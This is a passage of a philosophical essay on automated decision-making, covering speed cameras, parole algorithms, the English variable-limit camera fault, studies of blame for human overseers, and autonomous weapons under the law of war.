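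Most speeding fines are outside this argument. The stakes are usually low, and Susienka says her concerns apply mainly to AI that generates content or makes predictions. She objects to systems that judge a person by her postcode or her parents' actions, since she deserves a judgment about her own case and not a report about people like her. A radar set measures the driver's own car, while a parole computer that predicts reoffending relies on what other prisoners did. (She also claims that probability tells us nothing about an individual case, which goes too far. A surgeon who says that nine in ten patients survive an operation has told this patient something useful.)

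Exempting the fine because nobody has a role towards the driver is less convincing. Susienka includes the duties that citizens have to one another, and the officials who collect fines also have roles. Governments can also abolish roles. Since the Mulder Act, most Dutch drivers who would once have gone before a criminal court no longer meet a judge. If removing the judge were enough to remove the duty, a government could escape its duty to burglars in the same way.

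It seems more plausible that the state owes a person a human decision-maker when enough is at stake. On this view, a €104 fine is too small to require one. The delivery driver who could lose his licence, and with it £12,000 in wages, may be owed one, even though the same kind of machine caught him.

People seem to value having someone bear the weight of a decision that harms them, though a sceptic could ask what good it does them. A judge who lies awake after sending a man to prison doesn't shorten his sentence. But a patient whose doctor tells her that no treatment will help, and who can see that the doctor finds it hard to say, gets something that a correct printout wouldn't give her. She would probably give it up for a better chance of survival. Susienka accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, but she wants people to be clear about what they lose by it.

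She believes that people who hand over their decisions also lose something, because they may stop asking whether the law is right. A judge may start to wonder about this when she has to apply a harsh law to the man in front of her. This part of her argument applies to speed cameras, at least to the scheme as a whole. Officers who had to ask drivers for €430 face to face would hear every day what people thought of the amount. Nobody can know whether Dutch ministers would then have raised fines by less, but a regular public review of the tariff would deal with this problem better than a separate human decision about each fine.

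### Judges who could be in the dock

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) defend human judgment on grounds of democratic equality, a defence meant to hold even if machines made fewer errors.

1. In a democracy, the people who make decisions about others should themselves be liable to such decisions.
2. A machine can't be a defendant.
3. So a machine shouldn't judge defendants.

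Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror can look at the accused and think that she could have been the one on trial if her life had gone differently, and the accused knows that the juror can think this. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges and jurors when it has robot defendants.

A speed camera can't be fined for speeding, so it fails this test. It passes if it is enough for the people who wrote the rule to be liable, because members of parliament also drive and cameras photograph their cars like anyone else's. The West Point students didn't want to be policed by the programs they were writing, and it would have been better to apply this test before finishing them.

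Formal liability to the same fine may not mean much, since a minister who pays €104 without noticing is not in the position of someone who has to borrow it. Human judges aren't always in the position of the people they judge either. A citizen who hears immigration cases can order a man's deportation although no court could deport her. Unless her work is illegitimate, role reversal can't be an absolute requirement, and she has to make up for the lack of it by imagining what deportation would be like.

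Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that reversible roles are a formal ideal that serves further ends, and that a system with AI judges might achieve those ends in other ways. If one such end is to stop officials from imposing rules they wouldn't accept themselves, publishing the rule and applying it to everyone partly achieves this. This works much better for a speed limit than for a parole rule, because few people who write parole rules expect to be subject to them.

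*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) answers the general challenge by connecting role reversal with mercy, which it considers central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. One reason to think mercy can't be automated is that it goes to people who have no right to it. If a program cancelled every driver's first fine, drivers would soon feel entitled to a free first offence, and cancelling the fine would no longer be mercy.

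A camera with a fixed tariff can't show mercy, but the Queensland officers who never let anyone off with a warning don't show it either. Most drivers can do without mercy when the penalty is a small fine, and a prosecutor can still show it on appeal. The lack of mercy would be more serious if the penalty were a prison sentence. Someone who thinks courts should sometimes be merciful therefore has good reason to keep a person in the process who can reduce the sentence, though that person wouldn't have to decide every question in the case.

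### The reason given and the real reason

People also object that machines can't explain their decisions. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, finds that this demand for an explanation has two parts. The person affected wants to know what actually led to the decision and what justifies it. She wants the two to match, since otherwise a judge could rule against her out of prejudice and then write a respectable opinion. Cox calls an answer that meets both demands an aligned explanation.

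1. In some high-stakes cases, such as court cases, people have a right to an aligned explanation.
2. Complex machines can't give one, because nobody can follow their workings or see why the factors they use should matter.
3. Human judges can give one.
4. So human judges should decide these cases.

A simple speed camera meets this standard well. The car's corrected speed was 60, the limit was 50, and the table sets a fine of €95 for the difference. The authority justifies the fine with the same facts that produced it. Lawmakers would still have to explain why the table sets that amount. If anything, this argument favours the camera over an officer with hidden motives, and it applies more to trained models than to machines in general.

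Cox rejects the third premise. She argues that even a conscientious, unbiased judge often can't give an aligned explanation if he is uncertain what he ought to do and responds rationally to that uncertainty.

In her example, a self-driving car is heading out of control towards a crowded junction. A researcher called Turner hacks into it and forces it to turn, which saves the crowd but injures a cyclist called Primo. Primo sues Turner. The judge thinks two views of the law are equally likely to be correct. On the first, Turner has to pay because she used Primo as a means to save others. On the second, she owes nothing because she acted out of public necessity. On either view, the answer is obvious and getting it wrong would be serious.

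| Ruling | If the first view is correct | If the second view is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Primo wins | Right | Obviously wrong |
| Turner wins | Obviously wrong | Right |
| Turner wins, and the judge says he tossed a coin | Obviously wrong | Obviously wrong |

Since the first two rulings look equally good to the judge, it is rational for him to toss a coin between them. If Turner wins the toss and the judge admits in his opinion that he tossed a coin, he issues the third ruling, which is wrong on both views because both deny that the case is a toss-up. So he should issue the second ruling and give the usual legal reasons for it, which may be good reasons even though the coin settled the case.

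Few judges toss coins, but Cox argues that the same problem arises when a judge leans towards one view, or uses a more sophisticated method such as weighing how bad each possible mistake would be. Easy cases don't avoid the problem entirely either. If every view the judge takes seriously gives the same answer, no one can tell from his opinion whether he follows a sound view or a bad one that happens to give the same answer in this case.

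Her example doesn't show that judges' explanations are worthless. The judge considered the law and narrowed the choice to two rulings before he tossed the coin. He could write that the question was close, as judges sometimes do, though Cox thinks such candour has a drawback. A defender of explanation could ask only for public reasons good enough to survive an appeal. But a machine might be able to supply those too, so this weaker demand wouldn't clearly favour human judges either.

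Cox doesn't conclude that machines should replace judges. She thinks uncertainty about what we ought to do also undermines the argument that people have a right only to the better decision, because we may not know which decision is better. She thinks we should ask whether to settle such an uncertainty once for many cases or face it again in each case. For self-driving cars she favours a general rule, since nobody has time to deliberate during a crash, but courts may exist partly to confront hard cases.

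This better explains the claim that lawmakers supplied the reasons for a speeding fine. They could settle in advance what to do about someone driving at 60 in a 50 zone because few people seriously doubt what the answer should be. People are much less sure how to weigh a prisoner's remorse against the risk that he will reoffend. If programmers settled that for every prisoner at once, nobody would have to reconsider the answer when a particular prisoner's case made it look wrong.

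### A prisoner who prefers the machine

These objections give the ordinary speeding driver at most a slight complaint, because she was warned, loses little and can find out exactly why she has to pay. They are strongest for a criminal sentence, which ought to express condemnation, leave room for mercy and come from someone who appreciates what prison will do to the defendant. For parole, the main remaining objection is that a person should bear the weight of keeping a man in prison, though there are also doubts about fixing the answer in advance. Disqualification from driving falls between the fine and the criminal sentence, and the case for a human decision is stronger when the driver's job depends on the licence.

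Even for parole, if the board makes more mistakes than the machine, requiring a human decision keeps some prisoners locked up whom the machine would have released. Respect for those prisoners would be a strange reason to keep the board.

One solution is to let each prisoner choose. If the human decision is owed to him, he should be able to give it up. Susienka says she doesn't want to stop people from having AI judges if they prefer them, and she mentions people who have faced bias in a country that applies its laws unequally.

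Some defenders of robotic weapons argue that civilians would rather face robots than badly trained or racist soldiers. Sparrow replies that this preference is hardly consent, because the attacking army controls both options and the civilians may have done nothing to deserve either. A state that offers a Black prisoner a choice between a fair machine and a prejudiced board is in a similar position. He would be sensible to choose the machine, but the state couldn't cite his choice as proof that he had no complaint, since it could have given him a fair board.

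## Who answers for a wrongful decision

A driver who gets a fine she didn't owe will want her money back, and may also want someone to admit the mistake and perhaps lose their job over it. If a machine rather than a police officer issued the ticket, she may not know whom to be angry with, and some philosophers think that in certain cases she couldn't fairly be angry with anyone. They call it a responsibility gap when a machine does harm and no human can fairly be held responsible. If more sophisticated machines leave such a gap and speed cameras don't, an objector can cite this as the difference required in step 5.

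### A weapon that bombs surrendering soldiers

Sparrow made a well-known version of this argument in 2007, nine years before his paper on respect. In his example, as Simpson and Müller (2015) describe it in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. The aircraft has reasons for the attack, but none that could justify it. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom they should charge in this case. His argument runs roughly as follows.

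1. Armies may use a weapon that is likely to kill people wrongfully only if someone is responsible for those killings.
2. The designers aren't responsible, because they built the weapon to learn from experience and can no longer predict or control what it does.
3. The commander isn't responsible, because she answers for what a subordinate does in obeying her orders, and this weapon may depart from them.
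4. The machine isn't responsible, because nobody can punish something that can't suffer. If it could suffer, its life would probably matter too, and sending it to war in a soldier's place would have no moral advantage.
5. So nobody is responsible, and armies may not use such weapons.

Premises 2 and 3 apply only to machines with some autonomy. Sparrow has in mind a machine that acts for reasons well enough to relieve people of responsibility, but not well enough to be responsible itself. He compares it to a child soldier. A speed camera has nothing like this autonomy. The people who set its threshold know what it will do when a car passes at 60, so they can't blame the camera if the threshold is unjust. Sparrow's argument would therefore permit the camera but might rule out a parole computer that learns from old cases.

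### Child soldiers, learner drivers and a collapsed bridge

Simpson and Müller use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and neighbouring countries and made them fight. The children may not have been fully responsible for the killings they carried out, but Kony and his lieutenants were, because they armed children who weren't competent to use weapons. Similarly, someone who lets a learner driver take the car out alone is responsible if she crashes. A minister who put an unpredictable computer in charge of parole couldn't excuse its mistakes by saying it was unpredictable, since that was a reason not to use it.

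They accept that a responsibility gap can exist elsewhere. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered a toddler, James Bulger. If the boys' parents couldn't reasonably have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully responsible for his death. A minister whose parole computer had passed ten years of careful audits before it made a terrible mistake would seem to have more in common with those parents than with Kony.

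Simpson and Müller apply an idea from engineering, the tolerance level, to failures that happen despite everyone's care. The tolerance level is how reliable a system ought to be, given what it costs to build, how useful it is, how much harm a failure would do and who would suffer it. Suppose a bridge with a 5-ton limit collapses. If someone drove a 7-ton truck over it, the driver is responsible. If the concrete failed because the engineer used too much sand, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if the cause was rain expected only once in 300 years, and a stronger bridge would have wasted money needed elsewhere, any deaths may be nobody's fault.

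A single failure often can't show whether a system was reliable enough. Simpson and Müller give the example of Mefloquine, a malaria drug that can cause hallucinations. If the acceptable rate is one patient in 1,000, someone has to count the cases to know whether the drug meets it. Even if it does, the company may owe compensation to a patient who has hallucinations, because it knowingly sold a drug with this risk. But it isn't to blame for selling a drug that is worth having overall.

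Simpson and Müller accept a smaller responsibility gap than the one Sparrow describes. In their view, a machine may sometimes harm an innocent person without anyone being to blame, provided it exposes innocent people to less risk than the humans it replaces, and the risk is as low as technology allows. They compare this to a dam above a valley that often floods. The villagers face a new risk, that the dam will burst, but they are better off if their overall risk of drowning falls.

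The first condition may be too strict for speed cameras. Cameras issue many more fines than officers do, so they may raise an innocent driver's risk of being wrongly fined, but they also lower her risk of dying in a crash. Most people would accept a slightly higher risk of wrongly losing £100 in exchange for that, so it seems reasonable to count both risks.

The philosopher John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome because they spare people the burden of tragic choices. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. A doctor who chooses between them may feel for years that she let someone die. If a program chooses by a fair rule, nobody has to feel this. That would benefit the doctor, although Susienka would say that the patient who dies is owed someone who bears the weight of the choice. Danaher's argument gives no reason to welcome a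 gap in speed enforcement, since leaving a faulty camera switched on isn't a tragic choice.

### Paying for a mistake and being to blame for it

Camera schemes avoid many of these questions by settling in advance who has to pay. In the Dutch scheme, the registered keeper pays the fine no matter who was driving, with three exceptions, so the authority doesn't have to identify the driver. If the fine was wrong, the authority has to cancel it and return the money. The manufacturer is responsible for supplying an instrument that meets the official standard. In Britain, the Home Office certifies cameras through type approval, which makes it easier to use their data as evidence in court.

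These rules don't settle who is to blame. Simpson and Müller point out that strict legal liability doesn't imply moral responsibility, and therefore doesn't imply blame. The table gives three hypothetical examples.

| What happened | Who bears the cost | Who may be to blame |
|---|---|---|
| A friend speeds in a borrowed car | The keeper | The friend |
| A technician skips a test and the radar reads too high | The authority, if the driver contests the fine | The technician, or a manager who left no time for tests |
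| A rare reflection off a lorry misleads a well-tested radar | The authority, if the driver contests the fine | Perhaps nobody |

The keeper in the first example has a reason to ask who was driving before he lends the car again, which may be part of the rule's purpose. He can also ask his friend for the money. But if the friend refuses, the keeper has paid for someone else's offence, and the state has not tried to find out who committed it.

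This arrangement is mostly good enough for a small fine. A driver who gets her €104 back within a week has little need for an inquiry into why the radar failed, though other drivers need one if the fault might affect them too. People would find the arrangement much less satisfactory if the mistake had put someone in prison.

### Motorway cameras out of step with their signs

On some English motorways and A-roads, electronic signs change the speed limit according to traffic, and cameras are supposed to enforce the limit displayed. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs these roads, admitted in *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (December 2025) that the cameras and signs had sometimes been out of sync.

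Suppose a sign changes from 50 mph to 60 and a driver speeds up to 58. If the camera still applies the old limit, it records her as speeding although she is obeying the sign. The Independent's *Speed camera error could see thousands of convictions scrapped* puts the delay at about ten seconds, in which her car would travel roughly 260 metres. In *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, Lightwood, then the roads minister, told Parliament that other drivers hadn't been given enough time to respond when the limit changed.

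The fault affected 154 cameras and caused about 2,650 wrong activations from 2021 onwards, or about one in 2,260 of the roughly 6 million activations on those cameras. Lightwood didn't say how many drivers had been wrongly penalised, but said the number would be smaller because not every activation leads to enforcement.

A member of the public exposed the fault with dashcam footage from the M5 motorway, after the police had wrongly sent a notice of intended prosecution. Tracey Westall, a non-executive director of the transport department, writes in an independent review that the fault might have gone undetected without this footage, according to Primary Ignition's *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras in 22 police areas caused* (2026). Daniel Doty in Baltimore also had a video. Most drivers who get a notice weeks later have no record of what the sign displayed and may assume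 they misread it.

The local police force told National Highways about a possible problem on 25 January 2025. National Highways informed the transport department in September, and in October it told ministers that the fault was national. On 17 October it instructed its supplier to stop sending data from the variable limits to the police.

The government promised to refund wrongly fined drivers and remove their penalty points. Police chiefs went further and told forces to cancel pending cases whether or not the fault had affected them. Tens of thousands of people no longer had to attend speed awareness courses, and forces dropped thousands of fixed penalties and prosecutions. Most of these drivers had presumably been speeding. The police let them off because separating them from the innocent would have been slow, and perhaps because no one trusted the evidence any more.

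Refunds don't cover everything a driver may have lost, because penalty points can raise the price of her insurance for years. When someone asked in Parliament whether there was money to compensate drivers for this, Lightwood replied that National Highways would consider each claim individually, according to Parallel Parliament's *Speed Limits* (2026). The Independent reports that drivers might have to prove such losses, so a driver who did nothing wrong may need to ask her insurer what she would have paid without the points.

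In November 2026 the Home Office withdrew the cameras' type approval after tests found another possible fault. Primary Ignition's *Home Office revokes type approval for HADECS3X cameras after 2,650 wrongful activations* (2026) reports that National Highways estimated the chance of the conditions for this fault arising at 0.1% at most, and that there was no evidence that it had affected enforcement. National Highways also ended its enforcement contract with the supplier, Verra Mobility.

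### Ten missed opportunities

National Highways apologised, and so did Lightwood, who added that the problem began when the cameras were upgraded under the previous government. It is less clear who accepted responsibility for more than putting things right. The government's guidance, *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*, explains that National Highways only supplies the equipment, and that the police examine the evidence and decide whether to prosecute. Westall notes that the police rely on the data they receive. National Highways bought the cameras on the basis that they had Home Office approval. All of this may be true, but a driver could ask each organisation who was at fault and still not get an answer.

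According to its terms of reference, the Department for Transport's *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue* (2026) was not for "determining liability, apportioning blame or disciplinary action". Such a rule makes sense because people speak more freely to an investigator who can't punish them. But someone else then has to decide whether anyone deserves punishment.

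Westall still criticised how the problem was handled. *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026), a blog post very hostile to National Highways, quotes her findings that staff made wrong assumptions about the problem's cause and scale, that some people's views went unheard and that senior leaders were slow to take ownership. She counted ten missed opportunities to deal with it. The chief executive, Nick Harris, announced his resignation in January 2026. Ames suggests that Harris resigned because of the fault, but offers only the timing as evidence.

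The idea of a tolerance level helps to assign blame. One wrong activation in 2,260 is a low rate, and perhaps nobody would have been to blame if the cause had been random interference that no one could prevent. But National Highways developed a data check to stop the wrongful prosecutions within months of discovering that the fault was national, so the risk had not been as low as technology allowed. Whether anyone was to blame for the earliest mistakes depends on whether a competent engineer would have tested what the camera does in the seconds after a sign changes. That test seems obvious, though hindsight makes this easier to say.

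The later mistakes are easier to judge. Almost nine months passed between the police warning and the decision to stop sending the data. If the fault continued at its average rate, it caused another 400 to 500 wrong activations in that time. Anyone at National Highways who knew of the warning and could have acted on it shares the blame for those activations, regardless of how the cameras worked.

Justin Madders, who succeeded Lightwood as roads minister, said ministers would not accept even "a hypothetical risk" of incorrect prosecutions. This is close to what Simpson and Müller call a strict tolerance level, which requires absolute reliability and makes somebody blameworthy for every failure unless they have an excuse. Taken literally, Madders's standard would rule out all speed cameras, and all police officers with speed guns too. It makes more sense as a refusal to keep using a system with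 a known fault that can't be fixed soon.

Responsibility was unclear even though the cameras followed simple rules, because several organisations each controlled part of the scheme. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for meaningful human control. A system has to respond to the reasons that the relevant people would consider decisive, and its behaviour has to be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do, where it fails and what effects it is likely to have. The motorway cameras seem to have failed both conditions, the second because apparently no one understood well enough how the signs and cameras worked together. An authority could try to meet the second condition by naming one official who has to understand the whole scheme, approve it and stop it if it goes wrong.

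### Whom people blame, and who feels responsible

*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference paper, tested how the human's role affects judgments of blame. In its first experiment, 260 people read about a hospital where an AI system for prioritising patients misclassified someone, who then died a preventable death. In one version a nurse had to approve the system's decisions, in another she could step in when necessary, and in a third the system acted alone. Participants rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse, the hospital board and the IT staff who designed the system.

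The ratings were almost the same whether the nurse was in the loop (the system needed her approval) or on it (she could intervene). Taking her out of the loop made a very large difference to her own rating (d above 1.39) and a medium to large one to the ratings of the IT staff and the board (d above 0.73). The system's rating stayed the same. People apparently care much more about whether someone could have intervened than about whether the system needed that person's approval. This could be hard on an officer who watches a queue of thousands of fines and can technically stop any of them, because people may judge her as if she had approved each one.

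A second experiment, with 520 people, again varied the nurse's role and also varied whether the system met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions. When it didn't, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, though the effects were fairly small, at about 2% and 3% of the variation in ratings (partial eta squared of 0.021 and 0.034). They held the nurse about as responsible whether the system was well or badly designed. The experiment used brief stories about a death, and people might judge a wrongful fine differently.

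Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem from the overseer's side in *Don't blame me*. They had 274 people monitor videos of a delivery drone that got into difficulty ten times. Each time, an AI system let the participant choose from all six possible actions, or from only four, two or one of them. Participants could also reject every action. In the last round, every choice led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure.

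Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, and there was no significant difference among those three groups. Participants with one action also made better decisions, because the AI always left the correct action available in the earlier rounds. They could also reject everything, as the others could, but participants did so in under 2% of decisions. It isn't clear whether people who felt less responsible put more of the responsibility on the AI. According to the paper's abstract there was no such change, but according to its results section there was a significant one.

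The drone was simulated and nobody got hurt, so the study can't show how a real overseer would feel. But its setup resembles the position of an officer who approves speeding fines. She can accept or reject each fine, but if the photograph gives her no grounds to doubt the radar, rejecting it would be arbitrary. Faas and colleagues, following earlier work, call such options pseudo-choices and warn designers against adding them to make oversight look meaningful.

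### When a human in the loop can fairly be blamed

Faas and colleagues say that people are typically morally responsible for an outcome only if they contributed to it and understood enough about the situation. An officer who approves a wrongful fine has contributed to it, but she meets the second condition only if she could have discovered the mistake.

There was a human in the loop when the motorway fault occurred, because the police examined the evidence before deciding whether to prosecute. But if the data showed the wrong limit, examining it more carefully wouldn't have helped. Blaming the officer named on the notice would have been unfair, and it would have drawn attention away from National Highways, where people could have found the fault. Requiring a second officer to approve each notice would have added another person to blame without making the fault easier to find.

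A human reviewer answers for a wrongful decision when she can see the mistake and has the time and authority to correct it. If a reviewer in Queensland looks at a clear photograph of a driver holding a wallet and approves a fine for using a phone, the mistake is hers. Even then, her employer shares the responsibility if it gives her only two seconds for each photograph.

People can also take responsibility without deciding individual cases. A minister who wanted a computer to decide parole could publish the error rate she considered acceptable, order independent audits, and promise to suspend the system if it exceeded that rate. If she ignored a warning, she would be to blame for the prisoners it wrongly refused to release, and voters would know whom to hold to account. If there was no warning and the system met a reasonable standard, some prisoners would still wrongly spend another year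 in prison, and possibly nobody would be to blame.

A conscientious human board can also refuse to release a harmless prisoner because of misleading evidence, and we don't usually conclude that its members did wrong. But the prisoner can know who made the decision and ask them to reconsider. When a computer decides, the minister would have to give him someone he could ask in the same way, who could see the computer's evidence and overrule it, and who had a duty to find out whether the same mistake had affected anyone else.

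## Decisions to kill: autonomous weapons and driverless cars

If a computer wrongly denies a prisoner parole, he can ask someone to reconsider, but a man killed by a weapon by mistake can't. Many people who accept speed cameras think that a human must make every decision to kill. If they are right, some difference between killing and fining should explain why. That explanation should also fit driverless cars, which will kill some people without anyone having approved the manoeuvre.

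### How a weapon recognises a target

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, described in a 2019 policy note how an autonomous weapon selects its targets. After someone activates the weapon, its sensors collect data, and an algorithm compares the data with a target profile, a set of measurable features that someone defined beforehand. If the data match the profile, the weapon attacks without a human looking at the data first.

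Suppose an army wants to use an autonomous weapon to destroy tanks in a valley. The weapon's target profile might require a metal object six to ten metres long, with a hot engine and tracks instead of wheels. An officer launches the weapon at noon, and at 12:40 it detects an object that fits the profile and dives at it. The officer chose the valley, the hour and the profile, but nobody chose that particular tank. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that whoever operates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

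An autonomous weapon applies rules in the same way as a speed camera. Humans write a rule for a class of cases, and a device applies it to an individual whom none of them had in mind. In September 2026, the chair of negotiations over a definition of these weapons explained that a weapon still counts as autonomous if people pick only a category of targets and the system determines which objects within it to attack, according to a transcript on the UN's website. It does not count as autonomous if people have identified a particular group themselves, such as one enemy formation. By that test a speed camera is autonomous too, because the authority picks a category (cars doing more than 50) rather than a particular car.

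Speed cameras differ from autonomous weapons in what they measure. A working radar measures the offence itself, but a hot engine is only a sign that an object is a tank, not what makes it a lawful target. The signs that a person is a lawful target are much less reliable.

### What a target lacks

The most obvious difference between a killing and a fine is that a killing can't be reversed. That is also true when a human gunner shells the wrong house, and few people conclude that gunners must never fire. As with parole, the seriousness of the harm is a reason to give the decision to whoever or whatever makes fewer mistakes.

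A driver can also object before she pays a fine, but the target of an autonomous weapon gets no hearing. Soldiers don't get one from human enemies either, but they can surrender, which is a little like one. The law of war forbids attacking a soldier who clearly gives up or is wounded and helpless. A rifleman may ignore raised hands, but he can see them and knows what they mean. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this law, finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking it, and its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) mentions the wounded and the surrendering as well as civilians. A cruise missile can't accept a surrender either, so this objection matters most for machines that would replace soldiers at close range, where people have a chance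 to give up.

Whether someone is a lawful target also depends on status and context. Attackers may aim at members of the armed forces and at members of armed groups with a continuing combat role. They may aim at civilians only while those civilians take a direct part in the fighting, and if in doubt they must treat a person as a civilian. Article 36 points out that detecting a firearm wouldn't establish that someone is a lawful target, even when combined with the person's clothing, gestures, height and location. A shepherd, for example, may carry a rifle to protect his goats.

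Suppose 100 of a town's 10,000 adults are fighters, and a weapon's target profile fits 95% of the fighters and 1% of the civilians. If the weapon attacked everyone who fitted the profile, it would attack 95 fighters and 99 civilians. The same error rates would harm far fewer civilians if the targets were tanks, because hardly any civilians own something that looks like a tank.

Human approval of each attack doesn't necessarily fix a bad target profile. In "signature strikes", drone crews attacked groups of unidentified men because the men showed features associated with terrorist activity. Article 36 notes that humans intervened before and during each of these attacks, and that critics still objected to the categories used to select targets, partly because those categories weakened the protection of civilian men of military age.

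### What soldiers concede to each other

A driver can vote against the government that fines her, whereas an enemy soldier had no say in the profile an autonomous weapon uses to select him. But a German tourist photographed by a Dutch speed camera owes the fine even though she can't vote in the Netherlands. The soldier also didn't agree to the orders of the riflemen who shoot at him. If his lack of consent rules out the weapon, it seems to rule out the riflemen too, unless soldiers concede something to human enemies that they don't concede to machines.

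In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue that they do. They start from the traditional doctrine that soldiers on both sides of a war are equally permitted to attack each other, provided they fight by the rules. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Everyone has a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones. This is why foreign police don't wrong a tourist by giving her lawful orders.
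2. In war, soldiers meet this duty by giving up their claim that law-abiding enemy soldiers must not attack them, and they gain the same permission in return.
3. One can give up such a claim only to someone who can have duties, which requires an appreciation of what a human life is worth.
4. A machine lacks this appreciation, because it has no life to lose and no projects that matter to it.
5. An officer can't pass his permission on to a machine, just as an accountant may not send a client's private papers to another firm.
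6. So an officer who uses an autonomous weapon against soldiers wrongs them, even if it attacks only people whom he could lawfully have shot himself.

Skerker and colleagues say we can model soldiers as making this concession when they volunteer, though nobody actually makes it. They leave aside the harder case of conscripts. The model explains why long-range missiles are different from autonomous weapons. A submarine officer never sees his victims, but he picks the target and can understand what he is doing to them.

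One reply is that the argument fails whether the weapon is crude or sophisticated. A crude weapon is a tool, so the officer does the killing. A weapon sophisticated enough to follow the laws of war might be the kind of agent to whom soldiers could make the concession. Skerker and colleagues accept the point about crude weapons. They deny that a sophisticated one must understand morality, because soldiers break the rules of war not only when they know the facts and weigh them wrongly, but also when they mistake a camera for a gun, react too slowly or miss. A machine that rarely made mistakes of fact or execution might obey the rules as well as soldiers do without understanding why they matter.

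This gives an objector a way to distinguish autonomous weapons from the speed camera, which is crude enough to be the lawmakers' tool. But the same reasoning exempts crude weapons, so it can't be the whole case against machine killing. It is also unclear why soldiers couldn't make the concession to a machine if both sides would gain. They are modelled as conceding anything partly because the arrangement benefits everyone who fights, and a soldier might well prefer an enemy machine that always recognised surrender to a frightened nineteen-year-old who often didn't. Skerker and colleagues would answer that soldiers can't cede a right to a machine any more than to a toaster. They don't claim that their objection outweighs every benefit of these weapons, and one of the three admits to not finding death by robot worse than death by terrorist.

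### A missile shield, a sentry gun and a landmine

Some ships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. A missile has no rights, can't surrender and can't switch between being a civilian and a fighter. A sailor who had to approve each shot might have only a few seconds and would probably just approve it. The main danger is that the system mistakes an airliner for a missile, and the crew can reduce this risk by supervising the system and switching it off near civilian flights. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. The ICRC warns that these limits are loosening.

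The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. A tank remains a military object, whereas a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may have ordinary passengers again by the time a weapon detects it. The ICRC would also ban any autonomous weapon that reacts to a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person.

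Under these two rules, a machine could sink a warship with 200 sailors on board but couldn't shoot one of them on the beach. This makes more sense if the main worry is that machines will attack the wrong people, since a warship is much easier to identify than a lawful human target. It would be hard to defend if the objection were to machines killing people at all.

Suppose an army clears a strip of land along a border, puts up signs, and installs a gun that fires at anyone who enters. The rule is as simple as a speed limit, and the signs warn anyone who can read. But crossing a line doesn't turn someone into a soldier. The gun would kill a child chasing a goat, or an enemy deserter coming to surrender. Article 36 objects that such zones reverse the burden of proof, because a person inside has to show that he isn't a target, when the army ought to show that he is.

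A human guard who followed orders to shoot everyone in the strip would commit the same wrong, so the fault lies first in the rule. But a guard could see the child and choose not to shoot. The army could keep the sensors and let him decide whether to fire. His check would be more useful than an officer's glance at a speed camera photograph, because a camera on the gun can show him a child or raised hands.

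A landmine needs no software to explode when something heavy enough presses on it. This rule is completely codifiable and applies regardless of who is walking there, whereas a soldier who watches the path and sets off the same explosive by hand can at least see who is coming. The mine also keeps working after the war, when nearly everyone who steps on it is a civilian. Landmines are a problem for the view that killing by machine is wrong only when the machine is sophisticated. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines, which weapons law treats more strictly than other mines.

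### Harm by something that has no duties

The philosopher Linda Eggert uses the term "autonomised harming" for cases where an algorithm, not a person, determines whether to harm someone and whom. She thinks ordinary theories of permissible harm fit these cases badly, because they assume people with rights and duties on both sides, and a machine has neither. For example, if a man attacks you, you may hit him because you have a right to your safety and he has a duty to leave you alone.

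1. To violate someone's right is to breach a duty owed to that person.
2. A machine has no duties.
3. So a machine that kills an innocent person violates nobody's rights.

If a careless designer or commander caused the death, the case is easy, because that person breached a duty. Eggert is interested in machines that act so independently that no human breach explains the death, and she considers three responses.

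We could call the death bad luck, like a lightning strike or a shark attack. Eggert finds this inadequate because the victim seems to have a much stronger claim than someone hit by lightning. We could instead give up the first premise. Judith Thomson held that something can violate a right without being a moral agent, which would give victims of machines a firm claim to compensation. Jeff McMahan objected that moral constraints cannot apply to a falling boulder or a charging tiger. Eggert suspects that Thomson's view would work here only if we invented a new kind of agent that can violate duties but not fulfil them.

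Engineers could also make the machine behave as though it had duties by giving it a moral rulebook. This idea adapts John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without understanding the language. Eggert objects that this machine would lack what she calls moral receptiveness. It wouldn't perceive the moral features of a situation, reason about how they bear on one another, or want to get the decision right. She thinks some decisions ought to be difficult for whoever makes them.

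She doesn't say that every decision calls for this. It may be decisive in criminal sentencing but is irrelevant to sorting recycling. She doesn't say where the boundary lies, but thinks receptiveness probably matters most for judgments about justice and for decisions that sacrifice innocent people. A speeding fine under a fixed tariff seems closer to sorting recycling, since lawmakers have already done the difficult part. Receptiveness clearly matters far more in choosing whom to kill in a town full of civilians.

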